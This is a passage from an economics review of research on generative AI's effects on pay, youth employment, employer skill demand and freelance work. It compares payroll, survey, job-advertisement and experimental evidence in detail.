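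On average, pay rose with exposure. Technicians, clerical workers, and service and sales workers gained, while professionals and machine operators lost. Changes in tasks may explain this pattern. In surveys of what Germans do at work, workers outside the professions took on more knowledge-intensive tasks where AI exposure was high, while professionals did some of their usual tasks less often. This looks like AI substituting for professional skill, although the losses among machine operators don't fit a simple story of lower-skilled workers catching up.

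Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt (2025), in *AI in Demand*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for 2017 to 2023. They linked the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills in each occupation and local area to official records of workers' earnings. Because a booming local firm might both raise pay and advertise for AI skills, they predicted local demand for those skills from demand elsewhere in the country.

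The average worker's earnings did not change. The researchers then interacted AI demand with four levels of job complexity. When the share of advertisements asking for AI skills doubled, workers in the most complex jobs, whom they call experts, earned 0.65 per cent more, or about 400 euros a year. Everyone else earned up to 0.3 per cent less. Experts are only 16 per cent of full-time workers, so their gains do not show up in the average. The differences were larger when workers were grouped by earnings. In the lowest-paid tenth, the same doubling was associated with eight fewer days of work a year and 3.9 per cent lower earnings.

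This evidence suggests that AI complemented expertise, whereas in the earlier study it substituted for the skills of much the same group. Engberg and colleagues measure exposure by what AI could do, whether or not employers used it, while Storm and colleagues measure it by where employers sought people who could work with AI. Those employers may be the ones most likely to need experts. Experts gained less where AI could do more of their core work. Storm and colleagues found signs that AI replaced some analytic tasks in the occupations that use them most, such as software development, while experts in accounting and sales gained more.

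## Is AI reducing jobs for young workers while sparing experienced ones?

Since late 2022, American employers have hired fewer young people into occupations exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in those occupations has held up. Payroll records and a national household survey both show this, though they differ on which young workers were affected. Researchers still dispute how much of this AI caused, because some exposed occupations were weakening before ChatGPT's release, and interest rates rose at about the same time.

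This is a question about an interaction between AI exposure and age, a proxy for experience. The proxy is imperfect because a 40-year-old can be new to an occupation.

### The payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms. It follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. The records don't show which workers use AI. The paper sorts occupations into fifths using the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and workers into six age groups.

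Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent after November 2022, while in the other three fifths it rose by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Total employment in the firms studied rose by 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth, so there is no sign of general job losses.

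The table compares employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths, using firms with records going back to 2018. The figures are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Age | No controls | Controlling for the occupation's share of graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 (3.6) | −9.1 (5.3) |
| 26–30 | −4.8 (3.3) | −4.5 (5.1) |
| 31–34 | −1.4 (3.0) | −1.5 (5.1) |
| 35–40 | +0.1 (3.1) | +1.3 (4.8) |
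| 41–49 | +3.1 (3.2) | 0.0 (4.0) |
| 50 and over | −0.9 (2.9) | −2.9 (3.4) |

Without controls, the gap is 17 points worse for the youngest group than for the oldest, with a standard error of about 4.6 if the two estimates are independent. Adding the control for graduates shrinks this difference to about 6 points, with a similar standard error, so the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

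The researchers are unsure whether to prefer the column with the control or the one without it. If AI mostly replaces knowledge that people learn at university, the control removes part of AI's effect. If something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the control is needed. The two explanations are hard to separate in these data because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates.

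### Shocks to each firm

Firms that employ many young people in exposed jobs may also have had a bad few years for other reasons. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compare exposure groups inside the same firm in the same month:

ln(expected employment) = firm × month + firm × fifth + γ × (fifth × month)

The firm × month term absorbs anything that changes employment by the same proportion throughout a firm, and the firm × fifth term absorbs lasting differences in the jobs each firm offers. If a firm cuts every group by 10 per cent, γ is zero, but if it cuts its young software developers by 20 per cent and its young cleaners by 10, γ reflects the extra fall among developers. The method can't remove the effect of a shock to one kind of job in every firm, such as a general fall in demand for office staff.

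These firm-adjusted estimates were the headline figures in 2025. The first version, in August, reported a 13 per cent relative decline for the youngest group, and the November version reported 16 per cent. The 19 per cent in the August 2026 version is the unadjusted shortfall, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier two figures. The unadjusted shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025.

The unadjusted gap has widened, but the firm-adjusted gap has become less certain. For the 2026 version, the researchers improved how they match ADP's occupation codes to outside data such as the exposure scores, and filled in many missing codes. Under the original rules for which firms to include, the estimate for the most exposed fifth went from −11.7 log points (p = 0.02) to −5.3 (p = 0.26), despite almost another year of data. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth changed little, from −10.5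 to −12.8.

With looser rules that keep more firms, the current estimates are −6.8 and −11.3 log points, both significant. These are roughly a third and two-thirds of the unadjusted gaps, so differences between firms may explain a good part of the headline figure. The most exposed occupations also show the smaller fall, which fits poorly with an explanation based on AI.

### Jobs where people hand tasks to AI

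The payroll researchers also put Anthropic's measures of automating and augmenting use in Claude conversations into one regression, along with total use. For people aged 22 to 25, one standard deviation more automating use was associated with 9.8 per cent lower employment growth (standard error 1.8), compared with 3.6 per cent for ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for people over 40. Augmenting use had no clear association with employment among the young, but was associated with 2.4 per cent more employment at ages 41 to 49. Conversation data from late 2025 and early 2026 gave similar results.

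Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this their most direct evidence on the mechanism, because we wouldn't expect it if interest rates or remote work were the cause. Young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI also fell most, by about 19 per cent, in the states where people use Claude most.

But the "automating" and "augmenting" labels may partly reflect other differences between occupations, besides how AI affects them. Accountants and receptionists rank among the most automating occupations, and registered nurses and maintenance workers among the most augmenting. A general shift in hiring from offices to hospitals and repair work would produce a similar pattern.

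### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the timing doesn't fit AI as the cause, and point to interest rates instead. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Critics have also named other possible causes, including overhiring by technology firms, remote work, and a job market with little hiring or firing (Fortune, 2026).

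Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to test when conditions in AI-exposed jobs worsened. They roughly estimated the probability of claiming benefits in each of 22 broad occupation groups by dividing claimants by employment. This risk is normally 20 to 80 per cent lower in highly exposed work. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off afterwards.

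Exposure to AI appears to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release, but once the model also allows the effect of exposure to vary with the interest rate, the post-ChatGPT effect is insignificant and adds almost nothing to the model's fit.

Insurance claims are a poor test of the payroll result because they count people who lost a job, and a graduate who never gets hired usually can't claim. Frank and his co-authors therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, which provide stronger evidence for their case. They found that the graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and that the gaps opened before ChatGPT.

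The payroll data also show that young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations during the pandemic, then fell 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap had returned to its 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022. The remaining 17 points of the decline came afterwards, and the gap kept widening while interest rates stopped rising and then fell. A correction after a hiring boom should have ended once employment returned to normal.

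Their direct test of interest rates is weaker. Controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to rate rises changes the estimate only from −17.9 to −17.8. But the sensitivities come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make or build things, so they may miss what higher rates did to software firms and banks. The gap kept widening after rates peaked, which is better evidence, though it can't rule out other lasting changes, such as remote work.

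Remote work makes beginners harder to train, and the jobs people can do from home are often exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler found that exposure no longer predicted the junior share of new hires once they controlled for remote work. When the payroll researchers ran nearly the same regression on ADP data, exposure still had an effect but remote work no longer did. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and classified people by seniority instead of age.

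### What household surveys show

Ahn and Carollo (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* that a study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), published by the think tank Economic Innovation Group, found no relationship between AI exposure and recent changes in employment or unemployment. Yale's Budget Lab reached the same conclusion. Both findings agree with the payroll study's results for workers as a whole. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of its ADP sample, so even a large fall in their employment hardly changes the total.

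The American Community Survey, a large government survey, provides a sharper challenge. For the same age group from 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was −2.2 percentage points in the survey (interval −5.5 to 1.1), compared with −13.2 in the ADP firms.

The two sources give similar results in professional services, information and finance, where the gaps are −21 and −23 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing 25 points faster in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, while the payroll data show it growing 7 points more slowly.

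Part of the conflict between the survey and the payroll data comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. Without weights, the survey's gap is −4.7, still far from the payroll figure of −13.2. Young people may have found AI-exposed jobs at employers outside the ADP sample, such as small firms. The payroll figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for larger white-collar employers but probably too large for the whole economy up to 2024.

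### Young workers without degrees

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, extend the survey evidence to June 2026 using the Current Population Survey. They had three language models rate how exposed 99,157 small pieces of work were to AI at four stages of its development, from the machine learning that preceded chatbots to today's agents. They measure how much each occupation's exposure rose between the first and last stages, and compare employment in the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2023.

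Each additional standard deviation of AI exposure was associated with 8.2 log points fewer workers under 30 (standard error 1.9). The estimates were +0.7 for ages 30 to 49 and −0.8 for ages 50 to 64, neither significant. For the years before ChatGPT, the estimate for the under-30s was −0.7, so there was no earlier decline by this measure. The most and least exposed quarters of occupations differ by about 2.6 standard deviations, which implies a gap of about 21 log points for workers under 30, close to the payroll figure.

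This result is also relevant to the education problem, because Dominski and his co-authors compare occupations with similar shares of graduates and similar ages. With that control, the age interaction remains in their data but mostly does not in the payroll data.

The estimate is less robust to the choice of period. Three-year comparisons ending in 2025 give a decline of 3 to 5 per cent, and the 8 per cent figure depends on the first two quarters of 2026. The estimate moved from −3.2 to −8.2 in one quarter, with standard errors of about 2.7, so some of the change is probably noise. Controlling for remote work leaves between half and nearly all of the decline, depending on the measure.

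The decline was 9.8 log points among young people without a degree and 2.9 among young graduates. Dominski and his co-authors conclude that attention should shift from graduates to less educated young workers. But the difference of 6.9 log points has a standard error of about 4.3, so the survey doesn't establish that graduates fared better.

The breakdown by occupation supports the same conclusion. Office and administrative jobs account for 42 per cent of the estimate, and customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter. Computer and mathematical occupations, where exposure rose most, account for 2 per cent. About two-fifths of the estimate comes from the comparison group, which includes nursing, where young people's employment grew.

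The payroll data are partly consistent with this. In occupations with few graduates, young people's employment diverged clearly between jobs more and less exposed to AI. In occupations where most workers have degrees, it fell overall and differed less by exposure. This pattern is evidence against the popular account that AI mainly keeps graduates out of professional careers, but it fits one in which AI does customer service and paperwork.

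### Fewer ways in

A group of workers can shrink because employers hire fewer people or because more people leave. In the ADP firms, departures fell at every level of exposure, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs, so the difference came from hiring. This fits the household survey, in which unemployment didn't rise among young people who had last worked in exposed occupations.

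Ahn and Carollo, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, studied these flows for workers of all ages. They combined the AI exposure of each worker's occupation with AI adoption in the worker's industry, measured by the share of job advertisements that mention AI skills. About a quarter of the labour force, including many lawyers, accountants and software developers, is high on both measures.

Between the end of 2022 and May 2026, unemployment rose by almost 1 percentage point among workers high on both measures, against 0.4 points among those low on both. The cause was a steady fall in the share of unemployed people who found work each month, while job losses differed little between groups. Moves from one employer to another also fell most among highly exposed workers, and from about 2025 more of them reported a change in their duties within the same job. Hiring of workers high on both measures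 recovered somewhat in early 2026.

Workers in exposed occupations are still relatively well placed, with lower unemployment on average than other workers. But labour-market flows suggest that experience protects people mainly while they keep their jobs. An experienced accountant who is out of work also takes longer to find a job than before.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't is more direct than using exposure scores. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger made this comparison in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using American résumés and job advertisements. According to the payroll and household survey studies, they found that fewer people entered junior roles and that firms adjusted through hiring rather than departures.

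The researchers using ADP payroll data can't compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, because ADP removes firms' identities. They also warn that firms already planning to employ fewer juniors may be more likely to adopt AI. In Denmark, young workers' share of jobs fell no faster in workplaces that encourage chatbots than in other workplaces.

### Does the age pattern mean AI complements experience?

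If AI caused the pattern, it widened the gap in job prospects between experienced and inexperienced workers, so it complements experience in the sense used here for employment. But the gap could widen even if AI didn't make experienced workers more valuable, because a firm that needs fewer people usually stops hiring before it dismisses anyone.

Suppose a firm employs 100 people in their early twenties and 100 in their forties. Each year 40% of the young group and 10% of the older group leave the firm or age out of their group, and the firm normally replaces them all. It then cuts hiring by a quarter at every age. After one year it has 90 young workers and 97.5 older ones, and after three years it has about 80 and 93. Employment falls much more among the young, even though the firm cut hiring by the same proportion for both groups.

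This simple account predicts that older workers' employment should fall too, by about 7 per cent after three years in the example. The payroll data show no such fall among older workers in exposed jobs, which suggests that firms cut hiring of beginners in particular. The evidence isn't decisive, though. If only 5 in 100 older workers left each year, their employment would fall by less than 4 per cent, which could go undetected with standard errors of about 3 points.

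The direct evidence that experience became more valuable is modest. Employment of workers over 40 grew no faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. It did grow faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, as rated by a language model for each job title, even after controlling for education. College graduates aged 30 to 49 also gained jobs in exposed occupations, by 4.5 log points per standard deviation of exposure (standard error 2.1) in the household survey, but pay was no higher after controlling for worker characteristics.

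Base pay in the ADP firms follows a similar pattern. Among people who stayed with their employer, it grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Starting pay rose a little faster for older recruits in exposed jobs and showed no clear relationship with exposure for young ones. This conflicts with the 7.5 per cent fall in junior starting pay that Azar and his co-authors estimate, although they classify people by rank rather than age and mostly use estimated salaries. ADP's figures also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. In the survey of hourly pay, the return to experience rose early in the career but fell later.

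Age may also reflect something other than experience. People aged 22 to 25 in 2026 were in their late teens when the pandemic closed schools, and many began their careers with remote colleagues. To separate the effects of youth and inexperience, researchers could compare people of the same age who have spent different lengths of time in an occupation. If AI replaces what beginners do, a 40-year-old who has just moved into bookkeeping should have as much trouble getting hired as a 23-year-old. Azar's results for pay give this explanation some support, since the largest pay losses in junior positions were among people over 40.

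## Which skills do employers ask for more, and which less, as AI spreads?

Schooling and experience measure skill only roughly. Two accountants with the same degree and years of work may differ in how well they write, analyse or deal with clients, and AI may change the value of each skill differently. Job advertisements list such skills separately. After ChatGPT's release, clients on freelance sites advertised much less routine writing and translation work, and much more work building chatbots. The evidence that AI raises demand for teamwork, resilience and similar "human" skills is weaker, and most of those skills don't bring higher advertised pay in AI jobs.

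### Skills in AI jobs

*Complement or substitute?* (Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Lightcast, which collects job advertisements from more than 65,000 websites and extracts the skills listed in each one. The first version of the paper covered about 12 million American advertisements from 2018 to 2023. The June 2026 version covers about 30 million advertisements, of which 10 million are American and the rest are from Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The American data now run to 2024, although the appendix still gives 2023 as the final year.

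The researchers used earlier studies to predict that AI would complement seven groups of skills and substitute for four. The labels "complementary" and "substitutable" refer to these predictions, not to findings. An advertisement counts as an AI role if it names at least one specific AI skill, such as deep learning. The table compares American AI roles with other jobs, controlling for occupation, industry, region, year, education and experience. The last column compares AI roles that ask for a skill with AI roles that don't.

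| Skill group | Predicted effect of AI | Odds that an AI role asks for it, relative to other jobs | Pay in AI roles that ask for it (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical proficiency | Complement | +27% | −3 (not significant) |
| Self-motivation and self-discipline | Complement | +25% | −6 |
| Analytical thinking | Complement | +19% | −4 |
| Resilience | Complement | +12% | +5 |
| Working with others | Complement | +12% | 0 |
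| Digital literacy | Complement | 0 | −11 |
| Ethics | Complement | −2% (not significant) | +1 (not significant) |
| Language and text review | Substitute | +12% | −7 |
| Summary and reporting | Substitute | +6% (not significant) | 0 |
| Customer service | Substitute | −14% | −10 |
| Office and financial administration | Substitute | −24% | −9 |

Odds are the chance that an advertisement asks for a skill divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30 per cent of non-AI jobs ask for analytical thinking and the odds are 19 per cent higher for similar AI roles, about 34 per cent of those roles ask for it.

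The differences were larger in some jobs where AI is newer. In office and administrative work, the odds that employers asked for self-motivation or self-discipline were about five times as high for AI roles as for other jobs, and the odds that they asked for analytical thinking were about three times as high. In sales, employers asked for resilience and teamwork less often in AI roles than in other jobs. In senior positions, the gap between AI roles and other jobs mostly shrank.

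These figures capture little ordinary use of chatbots. Of the 10 million American job advertisements, about 8,900 mentioned deep learning, 3,000 generative AI and 315 ChatGPT. An office job that involves using a chatbot all day counts as a non-AI role unless the employer names a specific AI skill.

The group names can also be misleading. More than half of the mentions counted as resilience are of tactfulness. Nearly all of those counted as digital literacy are of computer literacy, which employers of machine-learning engineers may take for granted. About nine in ten of those counted as language and text review are of English or speaking several languages, so the study provides little evidence about the demand for writing.

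Mäkelä and her co-authors left basic data skills, information management and forecasting off their list of substitutable skills, unlike earlier studies, because they thought employers were likely to ask for them in AI roles. Including them would probably have weakened the finding that employers ask for fewer substitutable skills in AI roles. The regressions also don't control for how many skills an advertisement lists, and a longer list is more likely to include any given skill. *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* (2025) deals with this by also measuring each type of skill as a share of all the skills in an advertisement.

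### Advertised pay

In the Lightcast study's regression on the 9,990 AI roles that state pay, only resilience has a wage premium, although the abstract mentions "meaningful wage premiums" for complementary skills. Roles that asked for analytical thinking or self-motivation paid slightly less than similar AI roles that didn't. The study also plots higher salaries for some complementary skills in management and in business and finance, but those comparisons have no controls.

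Even a clear premium would not show that AI complements a skill, because the regression includes only AI roles. If asking for teamwork went with 4 per cent lower pay in ordinary jobs and made no difference in AI roles (invented figures), AI would complement teamwork despite the zero premium in AI roles. A proper test would include both kinds of job and an interaction between AI role and teamwork, but the researchers don't run one.

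Jobs that require technical AI skills advertise higher pay. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that the premium is about 23 per cent, more than the premium for a master's degree. In the paper's own data, about ten million American advertisements from 2018 to 2025, the premium grew most at small and medium-sized firms after generative AI arrived. AI roles were also more likely to offer remote work and parental leave, but there was little sign that they offered more paid leave or tuition assistance. Specialists with these skills make up only about 1 per cent of the workforce, so their pay reflects a shortage of people who can build AI and is weak evidence of how chatbots affect the value of other people's skills.

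### Skills in other jobs

Mäkelä and her co-authors also tested whether employers ask for different skills for non-AI jobs in places where AI roles are more common. The table gives the estimated change in the share of non-AI advertisements that ask for complementary or substitutable skills when the share of AI roles is 1 percentage point higher. An asterisk marks estimates that are not significant.

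| Comparison between | Skills | United States | Britain | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Complementary | +0.57 | +0.75 | +1.66 |
| Companies | Substitutable | −0.81 | −0.17* | −0.31* |
| Industries | Complementary | +10.77 | +6.08 | +7.94 |
| Industries | Substitutable | −3.74 | +1.38* | +0.74* |
| Regions | Complementary | +4.46 | +1.25* | +18.23 |
| Regions | Substitutable | −1.51 | +1.24* | +3.96 |

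In American industries and regions, the complementing effect is about three times as large as the substituting one, but among American companies it is smaller. Outside the United States, demand for substitutable skills did not reliably fall, and in Australian and New Zealand regions it rose. The large industry and regional figures are also for a bigger change than most places have seen, because AI roles make up at most about 1 per cent of American job advertisements.

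Customer service accounts for most of the fall in the US. Without it on the list, only a very small negative relationship remains across companies.

The company figures compare different companies rather than following the same ones as they adopt AI. A software firm may advertise AI roles and ask its accountants for problem-solving, while a supermarket chain advertises no AI roles and asks for customer service. The two would have differed in this way even without AI, and Mäkelä and her co-authors acknowledge that this could explain the correlation.

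*How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026), a brief from the Luxembourg research institute LISER, reports a similar change in more than 75 million job advertisements from Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg. Vacancies requiring AI skills rose by 29 per cent between 2018 and 2023, and employers increasingly asked for judgement, decision-making and leadership alongside those skills. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the trend mainly reflects older kinds of AI and data work.

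### When the wording changes and the job doesn't

Job advertisements show what employers ask for, not whom they hire or what those people do. Castaneda and colleagues cite evidence that employers raise their requirements when workers are plentiful. Hiring in occupations exposed to AI weakened after 2022, so some employers may have started asking for analytical thinking simply because they had more applicants.

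Employers may also be using AI to write their job advertisements. A language model can add teamwork, adaptability and problem-solving to a vacancy with almost no effort, and companies with many AI roles are probably among the quickest to use one. They would then appear to want these skills more even if none of their jobs had changed. In Britain, Australia and New Zealand, the link between AI roles and complementary skills was mostly stronger in 2023 and 2024 than in 2018 and 2019, which fits this explanation as well as it fits a real change in work. Researchers could test between the two by comparing advertisements with what new employees say they do.

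Online vacancies also overrepresent office work. Computer and mathematical jobs make up 8.4 per cent of the American advertisements in the Lightcast sample but 3.3 per cent of employment in official figures. Food preparation and serving jobs make up 4.9 per cent of the sample but 8.6 per cent of employment.

### Fewer vacancies or different tasks

Other researchers count vacancies after sorting occupations by whether AI seems more likely to automate the work or to assist the worker. *Enhance or Eliminate?* (SUFE, 2026), a newsletter article from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, describes research by Srinivasan and his co-authors. In that research, American vacancies fell by 13 per cent after ChatGPT's release in occupations with many structured, repetitive tasks, and rose by 20 per cent in those with more analytical, technical or creative work. In *Displacement or Complementarity?*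 (Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan, 2025), employers also asked for less skill in the first group and for more complex skills in the second.

Autor and Thompson argue that a job should gain workers when it loses its expert part. Here employers wanted less skill and fewer workers, which suggests that AI also reduced the work left for people in those jobs.

Two larger studies also found fewer vacancies in work that AI could replace. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) describes an analysis of hundreds of millions of vacancies in 39 countries, which found that vacancies fell by 6.1 per cent on average in occupations with many automatable tasks. Liu, Wang and Yu used 285 million American vacancies to compare occupations that were similarly exposed to AI but differed in how easily it could replace workers, and found that vacancies fell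 in the more replaceable ones.

Hartley and colleagues, by contrast, find no significant change in vacancies in more exposed occupations. The results are compatible, because if vacancies fall in some exposed occupations and rise in others, a study that sorts occupations by exposure alone can find an average effect of zero.

Employers can also keep a job and change what it involves. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, had a language model extract the tasks from 9.4 million American vacancies posted between January 2021 and June 2025 and judge which tasks generative AI could greatly speed up. They then separated how much of the change in average exposure came from hiring for different jobs and how much came from changes in tasks within the same kind of job.

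Suppose (invented figures) that half of all vacancies are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.8, and half are for carers, with an exposure of 0.2. The average is 0.5. If analysts' share falls to 40 per cent and their exposure to 0.7, the average falls to 0.40. The change in hiring alone would have lowered it by 0.06 and the change in analysts' tasks alone by 0.05, a total of 0.11. The actual fall is 0.01 smaller because of an interaction, as the change in tasks applies to fewer vacancies once analysts' share has fallen.

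Hiring for different jobs accounts for 52 per cent of the fall in exposure to AI from the third quarter of 2023, and changes in the tasks within jobs account for 39 per cent. Among senior jobs, 71 per cent of the fall came from hiring for different jobs, while among junior jobs both contributed. Exposure scores that are fixed for each occupation miss the change in tasks.

Exposure fell mostly during 2023, when technology firms were cutting back for other reasons, and partly recovered afterwards even though AI use kept growing. The estimate of changed tasks also depends on the text of the vacancies, so it could partly reflect new wording rather than changes in the work.

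### Replaceable and complementary freelance work

Clients on freelance sites post short jobs and can stop at any time, so changes in demand appear quickly. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, grouped more than 3 million postings from a large platform, dated January 2021 to September 2023, into 116 types of work. They labelled each type with GPT-4o and checked the labels by hand:

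- **Substitutable (12 types):** a non-expert using a language model could do the work about as well as without one but with an expert's help.
- **Complementary (59 types):** the work still needs an expert, but a language model would at least halve the expert's time.
- **Unaffected (45 types):** a language model would help only a little.

These definitions are closer than the Lightcast lists to the meaning of "substitute for a skill" used here, because they depend on whether AI removes the expert's advantage. But they are based on ChatGPT as of November 2022, and later models can do more without an expert.

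After ChatGPT's release, postings for substitutable work fell by 24 per cent relative to those for unaffected work, partly because postings for unaffected work grew by 17 per cent. The researchers put the actual fall in substitutable postings at 7 per cent by subtracting 17 from 24, but multiplying the two changes gives a fall of about 11 per cent. Postings for complementary work as a whole didn't change significantly relative to those for unaffected work.

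Demand for "About us" pages fell by 59 per cent, for blog writing by 20 per cent and for translation between Western European languages by 23 per cent. Demand for fiction, editing and scripts for explainer videos held up, and postings for building AI chatbots nearly tripled. Estimates for single types of work are less reliable, since demand for some was already following a different trend before the release.

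The data also include the level of experience each client wanted. In a "novice" job, the client said they would hire an inexperienced freelancer at a low price.

| Experience wanted | Change in substitutable work | Change in complementary work |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | −17% | −15% |
| Intermediate | −24% | −3% (not significant) |
| Veteran | −26% | −4% (not significant) |

Experience did not protect freelancers in substitutable work. In complementary work, only novices saw a significant fall. Teutloff and her co-authors suggest that firms' own junior staff, now faster with AI, may have taken over jobs that used to go to inexperienced freelancers. But the evidence that novices fared differently from others is thin. The gap between novices and intermediates is 13 log points, with a standard error of roughly 9 if the two estimates are independent, and novice jobs make up only 8 per cent of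 complementary postings.

The researchers conclude that clients' budgets didn't change, but their estimate for substitutable work is a fall of about 12 per cent, with an interval from −23 to +1 per cent, so a sizeable cut is quite possible. The number of applicants per job rose by about 22 per cent, mainly because there were fewer jobs. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) likewise finds that jobs disappeared faster than freelancers left, and estimates that ChatGPT lowered the value of transactions by 31.5 per cent.

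Contracts and earnings measure what clients bought, not just what they advertised for. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports 2 per cent fewer contracts and 5 per cent lower earnings for freelancers in exposed occupations, with the largest losses among experienced freelancers who charged more for better work. This fits the results for substitutable postings, where demand for veterans fell at least as much as demand for novices. The losses are much smaller than 24 per cent, probably because an occupation covers many types of work and a freelancer who loses blog-writing jobs can move to editing.

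## Why do occupation-level and worker-level studies reach different answers?

Experiments that give workers the same task mostly find that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers, but comparisons between occupations find that young workers' position has worsened in jobs exposed to AI. The table sorts the main findings by how researchers measured AI and which outcome they studied.

| Measure of AI | Output | Pay | Employment |
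|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, with or without an AI tool | Weaker workers gained more in 7 of 10 experiments and rollouts | No data | No data |
| Each worker's own AI use | Time savings of about 3% (Denmark) | No average effect above 2% (Denmark); users' pay advantage largest among the least qualified (Britain) | Young workers' share fell no faster where employers encourage chatbots (Denmark) |
| Occupation's AI exposure | No data | Return to schooling fell; return to experience rose early in the career and fell late (United States) | Ages 22–25 fell 19% behind; no comparable gap for experienced workers (United States) |

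Benzell and Myers collected the experiments and rollouts. The Danish findings come from Humlum and Vestergaard, except for the time savings, which come from an earlier version of their paper (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). The British finding comes from Schulz and colleagues, the American findings on pay from Levy Yeyati and colleagues, and the American findings on employment from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Only the Danish research covers all three outcomes, so much of the conflict is between studies that measured different things. Even a single effect of AI can produce opposite findings, for several reasons.

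### Gaps within and between occupations

An experiment on one task usually compares people within one occupation, but the gap between high- and low-skilled workers in the whole economy also depends on which occupations AI helps. Suppose there are two occupations of equal size and AI is useful in only one, where it raises output by 0.20 log units for low-skilled workers and 0.05 for high-skilled workers. If high-skilled people hold 90 per cent of the jobs in that occupation and 10 per cent in the other, the average gain across both occupations is 0.045 log units for high-skilled workers and 0.02 for low-skilled workers. High-skilled workers therefore gain more on average, even though low-skilled workers gain more within the occupation that uses AI.

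| | Gain in the exposed occupation | Share of the group working there | Average gain for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-skilled | 0.05 | 90% | 0.045 |
| Low-skilled | 0.20 | 10% | 0.020 |

Studies can measure correctly and still reach different answers because they compare different groups. Within the exposed occupation the gap narrows by 0.15, but across the economy it widens by 0.025. A researcher who compares people in the same job will conclude that AI substitutes for skill, and one who compares all high-skilled workers with all low-skilled workers will conclude that AI complements it. A third, who has only occupation averages, will find that the high-skill occupation gained 0.065 and the other gained nothing.

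The gap widens in this example only because the two groups are spread so differently across occupations and high-skilled workers gain something. If the split were 80 and 20 per cent instead, both groups would gain 0.04 on average and the gap would stay the same. If high-skilled workers gained nothing, like the best American support agents, the gap would narrow however workers were spread across occupations.

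Lichtinger applies this reasoning to real jobs. If AI greatly raises the productivity of well-paid knowledge work and barely affects low-paid services, inequality between occupations could grow while inequality within each task shrinks. Educated Americans do work mostly in the more exposed occupations, as this scenario requires.

The result for pay also depends on whether exposed occupations gain or lose, and the evidence conflicts. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) finds that earnings rose in more exposed occupations, with little effect on unemployment. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) describes a state-by-state study of American industries in which more exposed industries gained employment and pay relative to less exposed ones, particularly for younger and more educated workers. But Azar and co-authors found that pay fell in exposed occupations,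 which by itself would shrink the graduate pay premium.

### Juniors and seniors do different work

Lichtinger also objects that experiments give juniors and seniors the same task, which employers rarely do. In a law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos while a partner manages clients and decides strategy. Junior analysts clean data and build models, and senior analysts interpret the results. Junior tasks tend to be more routine and involve more text, so AI can do more of them.

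Suppose a junior writes 5 memos a week and a senior could write 8 (the figures are invented). The firm keeps its seniors with clients, and each senior needs 10 memos a week, which takes two juniors. With AI, a junior writes 10 memos a week and a senior could write 12. In an experiment where both write memos, the senior's lead shrinks from 3 memos to 2 and the ratio of senior to junior output falls from 1.6 to 1.2, so AI substitutes for experience whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the firm, each senior now needs only one junior. Unless the firm finds twice as much work for its seniors, it will employ fewer juniors, and the gap in job prospects between juniors and seniors will widen.

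Experiments like these also leave out automation, because the worker always keeps the task and gets help with it. They can't capture a firm's decision to leave a post empty and have software do the work. In Ide's model (*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*), AI lets senior workers do more by themselves, and firms automate more early-career tasks than would be best for society.

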